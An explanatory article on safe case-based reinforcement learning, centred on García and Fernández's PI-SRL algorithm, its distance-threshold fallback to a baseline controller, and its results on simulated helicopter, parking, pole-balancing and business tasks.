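# Safe fallback policies in case-based reinforcement learning

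## Why a learning agent needs to know which states it knows

Case-based reinforcement learning is a way of building software that learns to act from its own experience. The software, called an agent, stores situations it has met, together with the action that worked in each. To act, it finds the stored situation most like the present one and repeats the action stored with it. When no stored situation is similar enough, some methods hand control to a second controller, a step called the *fallback*. This controller, the *baseline policy*, exists before any learning starts, and its designers trust it to be safe but don't necessarily expect it to perform well.

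In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) presented PI-SRL, a 2012 algorithm that they believed was the first to combine case-based memory with reinforcement learning for dangerous tasks. Related designs now range from laboratory robots to agents built on language models. Because of how reinforcement learning works, all of them need some way to tell which states the agent knows.

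### Learning to hover

An agent learning to hover a helicopter over a fixed point reads the *state* many times a second. The state here is twelve numbers: the helicopter's position along three axes, its orientation around three axes, and how fast each of those six is changing. The agent responds with an *action* of four numbers. Two tilt the plane of the main rotor, forwards or sideways, and the other two set the thrust of the main and tail rotors. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues used a reward that is never positive. It falls with the square of the distance from the hovering point and also penalises speed, a wrong heading and large control inputs.

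A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Wind and noise make the return from the same policy vary between flights, so the agent uses the average return. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows a given policy from then on.

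An *episode* is one run of the task. In the simulated helicopter task that García and Fernández used, an episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first. It crashes if it drifts more than 20 metres from its target, exceeds 5 metres per second along any axis, tips more than 30 degrees from its target orientation, or spins faster than two turns a second.

### What trial and error costs

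At the start the agent does not know which actions are good, so it has to experiment. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. With ε at 0.05, a 6,000-step flight contains about 300 random control inputs. Exploring this way loses a few board games, but it may crash the helicopter constantly, as García and Fernández (2015) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

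Lowering ε does not remove the difficulty, because an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, and by then the helicopter has crashed. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid such states without some knowledge from outside its own interaction with the world.

Ng and colleagues supplied that knowledge without having the algorithm learn in flight. Their aircraft was a 3.6-metre Yamaha R-50, and they estimated that an autonomous helicopter cost about $70,000. They recorded a human pilot flying it for several minutes, fitted a model of its dynamics to 339 seconds of the recording, tested the model on another 140 seconds, and ran the learning algorithm in simulation. On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable, and it hovered more steadily than the licensed pilot did.

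That approach requires a model good enough to trust. Without one, the agent has to learn on the real system, and the outside knowledge must take another form. An obvious candidate is a controller that already flies poorly but without crashing. The agent must then learn to outperform that controller without losing its protection.

### A memory that also serves as a policy

Case-based reasoning is a general approach to problem solving that grew partly out of research on human memory. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate it with a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, and who reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They add that the reminder should come from the symptoms and not, say, from the patient's hair colour. Most of the difficulty with similarity measures lies in separating relevant features from irrelevant ones in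 this way.

Case-based reasoning can be described as a cycle of four steps. The system *retrieves* the most similar past case, *reuses* its solution, *revises* that solution after testing it, and *retains* what is worth keeping. For an agent flying a helicopter, retrieving means finding the stored state closest to the present one, and reusing means sending that state's stored action to the controls. Revising means trying a slightly different action and checking whether the rewards improve. If they do, the agent retains the new action.

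García and Fernández store each case as a state, an action and an estimate of the state's value, written ⟨s, a, V(s)⟩. Aamodt and Plaza would call this *instance-based* reasoning, a simple form of case-based reasoning in which a case is little more than a list of numbers. They note that such systems need many instances to make up for their lack of general knowledge of the subject.

The collection of cases, or *case base*, is already a policy. Given a new state, the agent computes the distance to every stored state and performs the action stored with the nearest one. The distance is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two states' numbers. García and Fernández justify the lookup by assuming that nearby states have similar best actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

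Both assumptions are about *nearby* states, but nearest-neighbour lookup by itself puts no limit on how far away the nearest neighbour may be. Suppose every stored case comes from calm, level hovering, and a gust tips the helicopter to 25 degrees. The lookup still returns the nearest case, whose action suits a level helicopter and may well crash a tilted one.

To solve this, the agent treats a state as *known* if it lies within a *distance threshold*, θ, of some stored case, and as *unknown* otherwise. In an unknown state the agent retrieves no case, so its policy gives no action and the baseline policy takes over. If the baseline flew all the time, the helicopter would never hover better than the baseline can. The agent also can't collect a baseline action for every state in advance, because a continuous state space has too many states.

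### Three meanings of risk

Authors in this field usually call the quantity that triggers the fallback a *risk*, and that word has meant quite different things.

Some researchers define risk by the spread of the return, measured by its variance or its worst outcome. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, and the second returns 310 every time (both then collect the same small extra amount). An agent that maximises the expected return picks the first policy for an average gain of one point, while one that maximises the worst case picks the second. In the PI-SRL paper, García and Fernández call the worst-case rule too restrictive because it gives full weight to very rare events.

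Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, tie risk to particular states. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some limit. The return is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to fold the cost of an explosion into that figure when human lives are at stake. So they mark out a set Φ of *error states*, undesirable states in which the episode ends, and define the risk of a state s under a policy π as the probability of ending up in one:

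ρ^π(s) = P(some later state lies in Φ, starting from s)

Risk, the probability of reaching an error state, is different from variance. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible can be just as consistent as one that heads for the goal, so a small variance may go with a very large risk. Geibel and Wysotzki accept that a heavy penalty for crashing will generally steer the best policy away from error states, but the penalty doesn't show how probable a crash still is. They prefer to set a limit ω on risk and look for the policy with the highest value among those that stay below it. In one test, on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, each move went astray with probability 0.21 and ω was 0.13. The policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46, but its risk exceeded the limit on two squares. The policy with the least risk stayed under the limit on every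 square outside the error states and still had an average value of 0.442.

The drawback was small there, but the agent still has to learn ρ. García and Fernández object that the usual learning methods need repeated visits to error states before the estimate is useful. Those visits are tolerable in a simulator, but on a real helicopter they bring back the original problem.

PI-SRL therefore uses "risk" in a third sense, to mean unfamiliarity. Its *risk function* is 0 when the nearest stored case lies closer than θ, and 1 otherwise. The great attraction of this definition is that the agent can compute risk before anything has gone wrong, because the formula doesn't use error states, rewards or probabilities.

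### Fallback among the safe learning methods

García and Fernández divide the field into two families of methods, and these three meanings are split between them. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter, during learning, deployment or both. The first family changes what the agent optimises, and it includes both the worst-case rule and Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on error states. The second keeps the same objective and changes how the agent explores, mostly by using outside knowledge. A designer can supply that knowledge as a starting point, as a set of demonstrations, or as advice from a teacher during learning.

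Fallback methods are a form of teacher advice, in a group that the survey labels "ask for help" because the learner decides when to ask. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert. These methods depend on the signal that prompts the request. In 1997, Clouse had the agent ask whenever its best and worst actions looked about equally good. This rule works poorly in a maze, where one wrong step does little harm and all actions look alike in every square. A year later, Hailu and Sommer used distance instead. Their robot began with an empty neural network, and whenever no existing neuron covered a state, it called the teacher and added a neuron there. PI-SRL does much the same with cases instead of neurons.

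Since that survey, the field has leaned towards the first family. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the constrained Markov decision process as the prevalent formalism. In its standard form, the agent maximises expected return while keeping the expected total of some cost, such as time spent in unsafe states, below a set limit. The expected total can stay below the limit even when individual runs far exceed it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) argues that most existing guarantees hold only on average or only once learning has finished, which is no help when a single violation can wreck the machine. Keeping the agent safe while it is still learning remains an open research problem.

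### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A state's distance from the stored cases is an imperfect guide to its danger. A helicopter floating level and almost still, 12 metres from its target, may be far from every stored case and still be safe. If the agent switches to the baseline policy there, it loses a little performance. It is worse to treat a dangerous state as safe because it resembles a stored case. For example, a state at 5.05 metres per second is a crash, even though it is a close neighbour of a stored case at 4.9, just inside the crash limit. Wind changes how the helicopter responds to its controls, but it isn't one of the twelve numbers that describe the state, so the same state looks just as familiar on a gustier day.

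García and Fernández assume in their definitions that no known state is an error state and that a safe case-based policy never leads out of the known region. Whether these assumptions hold for a given case base depends on the task, and the risk function cannot detect whether they do.

The algorithm of Murali and colleagues uses a state's closeness to a visited state as evidence that it is safe. In their example, a Mars rover must start in states that its operators already know to be safe. Each state has a safety score that must stay above a threshold h, and the method assumes a known constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance. If a visited state scores at least 6 above h and L is 2, every state within 3 units of it must be safe. If the margin is only 0.2, the certified radius shrinks to 0.1. The agent must also be able to reach the new state and return. This method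 depends on knowing L, having a finite map, and knowing in advance where each action leads. A case base has none of that information, and its radius θ is the same everywhere, even at the edge of a cliff.

Unfamiliarity is thus a proxy for danger, and how well it predicts danger depends on the task and the design. Three questions apply to every method in the following sections.

1. *How does the agent decide that no stored case applies?* A single cut-off is the simplest rule. Set too wide, it lets the agent trust cases that do not fit; set too narrow, it leaves the baseline flying most of the time.
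2. *What measures similarity?* Plain Euclidean distance over the helicopter's twelve numbers treats an error of one metre and a tilt of one radian, about 57 degrees, as equally large.
3. *What makes the baseline safe?* García and Fernández assume a controller that can demonstrate the task safely and that, in unknown states, makes error states less likely and leads back to known ground. They ask only that its actions there be safer than random ones. A controller that has never crashed from a level hover has shown nothing about a helicopter already tipped to 25 degrees and falling, which may no longer be in a *recoverable* state, one from which the baseline can still avoid every crash.

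## PI-SRL: copying a safe controller, then improving on it

In PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), García and Fernández answer all three questions in the simplest available way. They use a single cut-off and plain Euclidean distance, and they assume the baseline is safe. The agent first builds a case base that imitates the baseline policy. It then makes small random changes to the stored actions and keeps the changes that seem to help, calling the baseline whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state.

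### The threshold test

The case base holds at most η cases. With d for Euclidean distance and sᵢ for the stored states, the binary risk function ϱ for a new state q is

ϱ(q) = 0 if minᵢ d(q, sᵢ) < θ
ϱ(q) = 1 otherwise

Every stored state is the centre of a ball of radius θ. The known region is the union of these balls, and the unknown region is everything outside it. Where balls overlap, the agent takes the action stored in the nearest case.

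Case-based systems had long used a threshold like this to decide when to store a new case. In PI-SRL, García and Fernández also used it to decide when to call the baseline.

### Step one: copying the baseline

The agent starts with an empty case base. At every step of every episode it does the following:

1. It finds the stored case nearest to the present state.
2. If ϱ = 0, it performs that case's action.
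3. If ϱ = 1, the baseline chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and the action as a new case, with a value of 0 for the time being.

If the case base holds more than η cases at the end of an episode, the agent deletes the ones it has used least. In the first episode, the baseline chooses almost every action. As the case base fills, the agent calls the baseline less often, and step one can stop once nearly every action comes from the case base.

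This step involves no random exploration. Every action is either the baseline's own choice or one the baseline made earlier in a state less than θ away. García and Fernández call PI-SRL "completely safe" if only this step runs. They base this on simulations in which it caused no failures, and they offer no proof. However, they expect the copy to perform no better than the original.

### Why storing everything fails

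García and Fernández also tested a simpler method on the helicopter task. They recorded every state and action while the baseline flew, then used the nearest record to choose each action. A hundred episodes of 6,000 steps gave them 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy crashed continually. A shortage of cases was not the cause, since PI-SRL's memory for the same task could hold fewer than 50,000.

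Small errors in copying the baseline compound. In a continuous, windy world the helicopter never meets exactly the same state twice, so the action it retrieves differs slightly from the one the baseline would have chosen. This moves it slightly off the baseline's usual path and into states with fewer recorded cases, so the next retrieved case is a worse match and its action is further off. After enough steps the helicopter is in a region the baseline never visited, because the baseline would have corrected the drift earlier, and none of the 600,000 cases is useful there.

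Any software that learns by imitation can have this problem. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states its expert visits. Over an episode of T steps, its expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, rather than Tε, because a single mistake may lead to states that the expert never demonstrated (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010). With T at 6,000 and ε at one in a million, T²ε is 36 and Tε is 0.006.

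That calculation suits tasks in which a copied action is either right or wrong. A rotor setting is continuous, so a copy is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in such tasks can be worse, growing exponentially with the length of the episode. If the system is unstable, as a hovering helicopter is, sometimes no method that learns only from an expert's recordings can prevent this. Simple copying works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also looks for a remedy in how the data are gathered, and in how the actions are carried out, rather than in the learning procedure.

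García and Fernández's results on other tasks fit this account. Storing everything usually failed in a pole-balancing task with episodes of 10,000 steps, but it worked about as well as PI-SRL's first step in a business game with episodes of 52 steps.

Step one of PI-SRL changes which states enter the memory. Once the first cases are in place, the agent's own choices steer the helicopter, so its copying errors determine where it asks the baseline for more cases. Ross and his co-authors built their algorithm DAgger on the same principle. It runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a modest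 constant, but otherwise u may grow with T, which would remove the advantage.

PI-SRL has no comparable theorem, but its threshold brings in the baseline before a copying error can grow very large. The experiment with 600,000 cases therefore differs from step one both in how the agent collected its cases and in having no fallback. García and Fernández report no test of the large memory with a threshold added.

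### Step two: improving the copy

The agent first estimates how good each stored state is. It flies a number of episodes with the copied policy and, for each case, records the return that followed the first time the case came up in each episode. The average of these returns becomes V(s), which is called a *Monte Carlo* estimate because it comes from averaging complete episodes.

The agent can then start exploring. In a known state, it retrieves the nearest case and adds a random number to that case's action. The number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so most changes are small. In an unknown state, the agent follows the baseline without added noise until it returns to a known state. It records every state and action but does not change the case base until the episode ends.

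When an episode ends, the agent adds up the rewards and compares the total with the best episode so far. If the total falls short by more than a margin Θ, which García and Fernández set at 5% of the best total, the agent learns nothing from the episode. In one helicopter experiment the best total was −13,940, so the agent learned only from episodes that scored above −14,637. This filter keeps crashes from corrupting the memory, because a crash brings a very large penalty.

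The printed version of the algorithm mistakenly sets the best total to 0 at the start. In the helicopter task, where all rewards are negative, no episode can come close to that total, so the case base would never change. A working version has to start from a total that the agent has achieved. The 5% margin also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding one point to every step's reward would not change which policy is best in episodes of fixed length, but it would change which episodes fall within 5% of the best total.

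From an episode that passes the filter, the agent learns in two ways. It adds all the unknown states to the case base, together with the baseline's actions and the return that followed each state in that one episode. For each known state it computes the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state that followed. The first two terms measure how well things went, and V(s) is how well the agent expected them to go. If δ is positive, the altered action replaces the stored one and V(s) rises by αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If δ is zero or negative, the case stays as it was.

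The rule uses only the sign of δ to decide whether an action changes. García and Fernández took this idea from CACLA, a 2007 algorithm by van Hasselt and Wiering, which had outperformed versions that scale the change to the size of δ. Ignoring negative errors makes sense because a bad result from tilting the rotor slightly further left doesn't mean that tilting it further right would turn out well.

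CACLA had no theoretical justification until Zimmer and Weng (2019), in *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies*, showed that its update approximates a standard method for improving random policies. They also found that the update needs more data as the number of action variables grows, and that it can move a policy away from a locally optimal setting. PI-SRL replaces the old action entirely after a single success, whereas CACLA moves its policy only part of the way towards a successful action.

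Finally, if the case base has grown beyond η, the agent again deletes the least-used cases. García and Fernández considered cleverer rules, such as deleting the cases that contribute least to accuracy, but these require repeated passes through the whole memory. They admit that their own rule may discard valuable experience of rare situations. The fallback makes this less serious, because a state whose case was deleted may become unknown again, and the baseline then handles it.

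### One episode by hand

In a simplified example, a helicopter moves only sideways. Its state is its position in metres to the right of a target, and its action is the distance it tries to move. The reward is minus the distance from the target after the move, and an episode ends when the helicopter is within 0.1 metres of the target. The baseline always moves it 0.4 metres towards the target, so from 1.6 it goes to 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and then 0.

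Let θ = 0.4. Step one stores all four states, because a distance of exactly θ gives ϱ = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let γ = 0.5. The cases at 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 then have values of −1.7, −1.0, −0.4 and 0. The baseline's total reward is −1.2 − 0.8 − 0.4 − 0 = −2.4, which is also the best so far. The margin is 5% of 2.4, or 0.12, so the agent learns from any episode with a total reward above −2.52.

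Now let σ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and suppose the first episode of step two goes like this:

| Step | Position | Nearest case | Action | New position and reward | δ | Change to the case base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6, distance 0 | 0.4 left, noise makes it 0.5 | 1.1, reward −1.1 | +0.10 | Action becomes 0.5 left, value −1.65 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2, distance 0.1 | 0.4 left, noise makes it 0.2 | 0.9, reward −0.9 | −0.10 | None |
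| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8, distance 0.1 | 0.4 left, noise makes it 0.5, and a gust adds 0.7 | −0.3, reward −0.3 | +0.05 | Action becomes 0.5 left, value −0.375 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.4, distance 0.7 | Unknown state, baseline moves 0.4 right | 0.1, reward −0.1, end | none | New case at −0.3: 0.4 right, value −0.1 |

In the first step, the helicopter reaches 1.1, where the nearest case has a value of −1.0. So δ = −1.1 + 0.5 × (−1.0) − (−1.7) = +0.10, and the longer move replaces the old one. In the second step, the noise shortens the move, δ is negative, and the case keeps its action. The episode's total of −2.4 is above −2.52, so all these changes take effect.

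The third step is less reassuring because the gust alone made the new action look better. In calm air the same move would have ended at 0.4, with a reward of −0.4 and a δ of exactly 0, and the agent would have kept the old action. The rule raises stored values when δ is positive but never lowers them when it is negative, so it doesn't directly correct a lucky result. García and Fernández say this form of updating can be understood as "risk-seeking", because it gives weight only to outcomes that beat expectations. That is odd for a safe learning method, though the small size of each change limits the harm.

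Luck affects the filter too. If the gust had blown to the right, the helicopter would have been back at 1.1 after the third step with a total of −3.1, and the agent would have discarded the whole episode, including the useful discovery in step 1. The best total never falls, so one episode on an unusually calm day can set a standard that later episodes rarely meet.

### Choosing θ, the memory size and σ

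For the threshold, García and Fernández run the baseline once and take the mean distance between successive states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ:

θ = [d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)] / (n − 1)

A state is then known if it lies within one ordinary step of a stored one. This distance is exactly 0.4 in the toy task. In the real tasks, it is 0.3 for the helicopter, 0.02 for pole-balancing, 0.01 for parking a car and 100 for the business game, where the state includes quantities such as costs. The car moves half a metre per step, so García and Fernández presumably rescaled its states before measuring distances.

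The rule needs no knowledge of the task and no risky trials. But it bases θ on how much the baseline changes the state per step, which has little to do with how far from its stored state an action can be trusted. If one baseline changes the state twice as much per step as another, its θ is about twice as large, even if the dangers are in the same places.

The memory size η comes from several runs of the baseline from the same start. The agent will need the n states of the first run, plus extra cases wherever the other runs stray from it. For each step i, García and Fernández find the greatest distance Dᵢ between the first run and any other run at that step, and count how many intervals of length θ fit into it:

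η = n + ⌊D₁/θ⌋ + ⌊D₂/θ⌋ + … + ⌊Dₙ/θ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If nothing is random, all the runs coincide and η = n. For the helicopter, the formula gave 49,735. With 6,000 steps in an episode, that is about seven cases per step beyond the one needed without randomness, so at a typical step the runs lay at least seven thresholds apart.

This formula counts intervals along a line, but covering a set of states in twelve dimensions could take far more balls. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if the baseline's runs stay close to a few paths. For a complicated baseline, the necessary memory may be too large to search in time. García and Fernández suggest raising θ when this happens, though they warn that performance may suffer. A larger θ also means that the agent applies cases to states further from where it learned them.

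There is no such formula for setting the exploration noise, σ. García and Fernández start at σ = 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raise it from run to run until the policy is good enough or the amount of damage is too high. At σ = 0 the stored actions never change, while at high σ the agent often leaves the known region and fails more often. The drawback is that a crash is the sign that σ is too high. García and Fernández (2019) later acknowledge in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that tuning by experiment causes failures during the search for settings that avoid them. They recommend small increases, but even those could destroy a real helicopter.

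### What the safety of the method rests on

If the assumptions in García and Fernández's definition of a safe policy hold, an agent that follows the policy without exploring can't crash. But a known state can be an error state unless every stored state lies more than θ from the nearest error state. PI-SRL doesn't check this, and couldn't without knowing where the error states are. Suppose a wall stands 1.9 metres to the right of the toy helicopter's target. The baseline flies safely from 1.6 metres, and step one stores that state. With θ at 0.4, every position up to 2.0 metres counts as known, including positions inside the wall, so a gust towards the wall would not trigger the fallback.

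The definition also says that the policy *always* stays within the known region, which is hard to satisfy when there is enough randomness. A case base is safe only under the conditions in which the agent built it, as García and Fernández found in the parking task. They built a case base while the car's steering had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then raised the noise to 0.3 and ran step two with σ at 0, so that the agent took no exploratory risks. The car still kept hitting the wall, because the extra noise carried it out of the region in which its copied policy was safe.

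Once exploration starts, the agent routinely leaves the known region. In the helicopter task, García and Fernández later counted about 667 unknown states in a typical episode of 6,000 steps, or one step in nine. Safety during those steps depends on the baseline policy, and they concede that the binary risk function may activate it too late to prevent a crash.

When an episode passes the filter, every unknown state in it also becomes known, and the known region extends up to θ beyond each of them. On its next visit, the agent takes the action the baseline chose there once and adds noise to it, instead of calling the baseline again. In the toy task, the agent has been to −0.3 only once, but it will now experiment anywhere between −0.7 and 0.1. This exploration lets the agent find better routes, but it can also gradually extend the known region towards a cliff. García and Fernández acknowledge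 that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error states, the agent will often explore into them.

Crashes don't shrink the set of states the agent treats as known. The agent discards bad episodes, so its case base has no record of where it crashed, and the agent can make the same mistake again. García and Fernández suggest, as future work, a mechanism to detect when a known state can lead directly to an error state.

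The two smoothness assumptions justify PI-SRL's nearest-case lookup. Exploration depends on them too, because without them even a tiny change to an action could lead to a very different state. García and Fernández also assume that an optimal action never leads to an error state.

The assumption that nearby states have similar optimal actions fails where the agent must choose between two routes. A car heading straight for an obstacle should steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre, so the action stored for one state may be the worst choice in an almost identical one. García and Fernández's parking task has such an obstacle in the middle, and PI-SRL still learned to park there. The method can evidently still work when the assumption fails in a few places, provided that the agent seldom visits them or has stored cases close together on both sides.

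The assumption that similar actions have similar effects fails at points of contact. A few centimetres of extra movement make almost no difference in the open but can cause a collision next to a wall. Even away from walls, the assumption doesn't quantify "similar". García and Fernández assume only that some smoothness exists, which isn't enough to calculate a safe value for either θ or σ without a known limit like Murali and colleagues' L.

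## PI-SRL in four simulated tasks

No formula gives safe values of θ or σ for PI-SRL, so evidence for the method has to come from trials. García and Fernández published theirs in 2012, on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter and managing a company. Simulation let them count crashes without causing real damage.

### The tasks and the rival methods

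The car in the parking task is four metres long and moves at a constant one metre per second. Twice a second, the agent reads the car's position and angle and chooses how sharply to steer. An obstacle stands between the start and the garage, and the car can take a longer or a shorter route around it. The agent earns up to 10 points for parking in the middle of the garage, loses 1 for hitting the wall or the obstacle, and loses 0.1 for every other step.

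In pole-balancing, the agent pushes a cart back and forth along a track to keep a pole upright. Each step earns at most 1 point. An episode lasts 10,000 steps unless the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The helicopter task is the one described earlier.

The agent manages a company in SIMBA, a business simulator for students and executives. It reads twelve figures, such as material costs and financial expenses, and sets ten others, such as the selling price and the advertising budget. It competes with five other companies, each run by a hand-written program. An episode lasts 52 rounds of decisions but ends early in bankruptcy if the company's losses exceed 10% of its net assets.

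García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. One was an evolutionary method by Martín and de Lope, which had won the helicopter event at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. It keeps a population of neural networks, each a complete policy, and makes new ones by recombining and slightly altering old ones. Several of the initial networks imitate controllers that don't crash, including PI-SRL's baseline.

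The other rival was Geibel and Wysotzki's method, in a version that looks for the policy with the highest value of

ξV(s) − ρ(s)

where ρ is the probability of reaching an error state. At ξ = 0 only the risk counts, and at a large ξ the agent almost ignores it. Geibel and Wysotzki had worked with finite sets of actions, so García and Fernández built a continuous version themselves, using a case base that began as PI-SRL's copy of the baseline. That gave both methods the same start, but it also means that some of this rival's weakness may come from the adaptation.

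The main comparisons use averages over ten runs. They don't include an ideal explorer, because nobody knows the best way to explore these tasks.

### How good the copies were

In the first step, the agent only imitates the baseline. In parking and pole-balancing, nearly every action came from the case base after 40 to 50 trials, and the agent had not failed once. In SIMBA, the shift to the case base took about 25 episodes. The table gives average rewards per episode, and its last column is for a simpler method that stores every state and action the baseline produces.

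| Task | Baseline | PI-SRL's copy | Storing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 4.75 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| Pole-balancing | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, with failures in most runs |
| Helicopter | −78,036 | −85,130, without crashes | Constant crashes |
| SIMBA | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | €3.98 million |

The copy lost less than 1% of the baseline's reward in pole-balancing, 9% in the helicopter task and 23% in SIMBA, so imitation became less exact as the states and actions grew more complicated. Storing everything worked in both parking and SIMBA, which have short episodes.

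### What the exploration noise bought

In step two, García and Fernández tried five levels of exploration noise in each task. The lowest was σ = 0, and the other four increased by factors of ten. The pattern was similar across tasks. At low noise, the agent rarely or never failed but barely improved. More noise increased both reward and failures, but at the highest level, reward fell while failures kept rising.

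In parking, the best total was 3,053 points over 500 trials, at a noise level of σ = 0.09. This is about 6.1 points per trial, compared with 4.75 for the baseline. The car collided 78.8 times on average, or in about one trial in six. The highest reward can come with so many collisions because hitting a wall loses one point, while a well-centred park earns up to ten. At the next lower noise level there were no collisions, but the reward was only slightly better than the copy's.

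The helicopter results are more encouraging than García and Fernández make them sound. They give totals for 5,000 episodes, which work out per episode as follows:

| Policy | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −78,036 | None |
| PI-SRL, medium noise (σ = 0.0009) | −36,020 | None |
| PI-SRL, high noise (σ = 0.009) | −15,140 | Few |
| Evolutionary method | −14,260 | Many more than PI-SRL at high noise |

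They describe performance at medium noise as "quite weak", which is fair compared with the bottom two rows. But the agent cut the baseline's losses by more than half and never crashed in ten runs of 5,000 episodes. This is arguably the most useful result of the four tasks for someone with only one real helicopter.

At high noise, PI-SRL came within about 6% of the reward of the competition winner, an evolutionary method, and crashed much less. The evolutionary method's crashes all came early in learning, while PI-SRL's came later. PI-SRL never lowers the noise level σ, so the agent keeps taking the same risks however good its policy becomes. An operator would presumably want to turn the noise off at some point, but the algorithm has no rule for when to do so.

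The best σ was 0.00009 for the pole and 90 for the company in SIMBA, a millionfold difference due partly to the actions' different units. Someone who starts at the recommended 9 × 10⁻⁷ and repeatedly multiplies by ten reaches the pole's best setting in two increases and SIMBA's in eight. Finding a good σ for one task therefore gives little idea of which values become dangerous in another.

### Comparing reward and failures together

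A method can earn a high reward and still crash often, so García and Fernández compared methods using the Pareto criterion. One result *dominates* another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. In parking, PI-SRL at high noise dominated the evolutionary method. It had fewer collisions, and it earned a higher total reward because it learned faster, though the two ended up parking about equally well. In hovering, neither dominated the other, because the evolutionary method earned slightly more reward and PI-SRL crashed less. In SIMBA, PI-SRL at high noise did better than every other method on both measures.

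No competing method's results dominated PI-SRL at its best settings in any task. This result is weaker than it sounds. A setting with no failures can be dominated only by another with no failures, and at σ = 0 PI-SRL mostly repeats the baseline's actions. Each comparison also included five PI-SRL settings, but only three for the risk-sensitive method and one for the evolutionary method, so PI-SRL had more chances to produce a result that no other method dominated.

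García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL had the best reward and the fewest failures in every task except hovering, but different settings of PI-SRL achieved these two results. In parking, the agent that earned 3,053 points crashed in a sixth of its trials, and the agents that never crashed earned about as much as the copy. García and Fernández do say that the choice between settings depends on what the user cares about most.

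The risk-sensitive method did badly because it has to learn ρ from failures. Its failures dropped only after it had done so, which took about 3,000 episodes in the helicopter task and 6,000 in pole-balancing. In SIMBA, the company didn't go bankrupt often enough for the method to learn ρ at all. PI-SRL's distance rule works from the first episode, and the risk-sensitive method's delays are the paper's best evidence that this matters in practice.

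### When conditions change after copying

In the parking experiment with noisier steering, the car kept hitting the wall with σ at 0, so García and Fernández's statement that step one alone is completely safe needs qualifying.

The extra noise tripled the car's typical steering error, from about 4.5 degrees to 13. When García and Fernández increased the noise further, the car collided in every episode. At the original noise level, the car had never hit anything under the copied policy, even with a little exploration noise added.

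The agent was running step two, but with σ at 0 this differs from step one mainly in when it adds new cases, so the result is relevant to the claim. Worse steering, like a change in the wind for the helicopter, doesn't make a state look less familiar.

It is harder to say which part of the method failed. If the extra noise pushed the car out of the known region, as García and Fernández explain, the baseline should have taken over and kept it safe. Perhaps the baseline couldn't control a car with such poor steering either. Or perhaps it could have done so from the start of a trial, but not after the copied policy had brought the car too close to a wall. The car may also have hit the wall without leaving the known region. García and Fernández don't report a run with the baseline driving alone at the higher noise level, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Anyone using the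 method would need to know whether to improve the baseline or hand control to it sooner.

The experiment tested whether noise in the environment could replace the agent's own exploration, and it mostly could not. The reward rose a little because the noise sometimes pushed the car onto a better route, where the agent stored the baseline's actions. But with σ at 0, the stored actions couldn't change, so the agent couldn't improve much on the baseline.

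### Starting from a memory that crashes

Other failures came from starting step two with a bad case base. In the helicopter task, García and Fernández replaced the usual copied case base, which averaged −85,130 and didn't crash, with three alternatives, all tested with high exploration noise. A poor case base averaged −91,724 and crashed occasionally. A very poor one averaged −108,548 and crashed in nearly every episode. A near-optimal one averaged −13,940 without crashing.

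The near-optimal policy got slightly better even with a lot of noise, which suggests that the filter on bad episodes works. The agent crashed more often when it started from the poor case base than from the safe copy, but it still reached a near-optimal policy. It crashed even more often when it started from the very poor case base, and it got stuck in what García and Fernández call a local minimum. The policy had improved, but the small changes that the agent tries could no longer make it much better.

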